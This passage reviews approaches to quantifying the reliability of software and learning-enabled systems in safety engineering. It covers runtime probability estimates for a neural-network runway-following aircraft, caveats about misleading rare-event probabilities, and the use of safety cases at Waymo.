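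Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives another reason to measure failure rates. British safety practice requires engineers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and knowing the failure rate helps them judge whether they have. Ashmore accepts that measuring it won't be practical for all software, so standards are unlikely to require it. But where measurement is possible, engineers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

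In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) aim to give a system a probability it can also use during operation. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. A statistical model continuously estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centre line. Images that look unlike the training images count for less as evidence of the aircraft's position. A low probability can trigger a response during the flight, which a written safety argument fixed beforehand could not do.

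The main objection is that such numbers can look more certain than they are. The runway model learned its probabilities in a flight simulator, so they may be wrong on a real runway. Delseny and colleagues warn that probabilities for learned components can be very misleading unless they are handled with great care, especially for rare events. Engineers can't count such events, so they calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how failures spread. As far as the group knows, the usual safety methods don't measure how uncertain the calculated probability is. Engineers compensate by making pessimistic assumptions, analysing the same system in several ways and revising the analysis after accidents.

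People disagree less about moderate failure rates than about extreme ones. Few would object to 3,000 realistic tests as evidence for a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. A claim of one in a billion, reached by multiplying several such limits, is much harder to defend. According to *CUBICS*, industrial safety arguments usually combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required.

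Waymo similarly uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version. A safety case is a structured argument that draws on a hazard analysis, acceptance criteria and test results. After release, Waymo uses crash statistics to check whether this process has been releasing safe cars.
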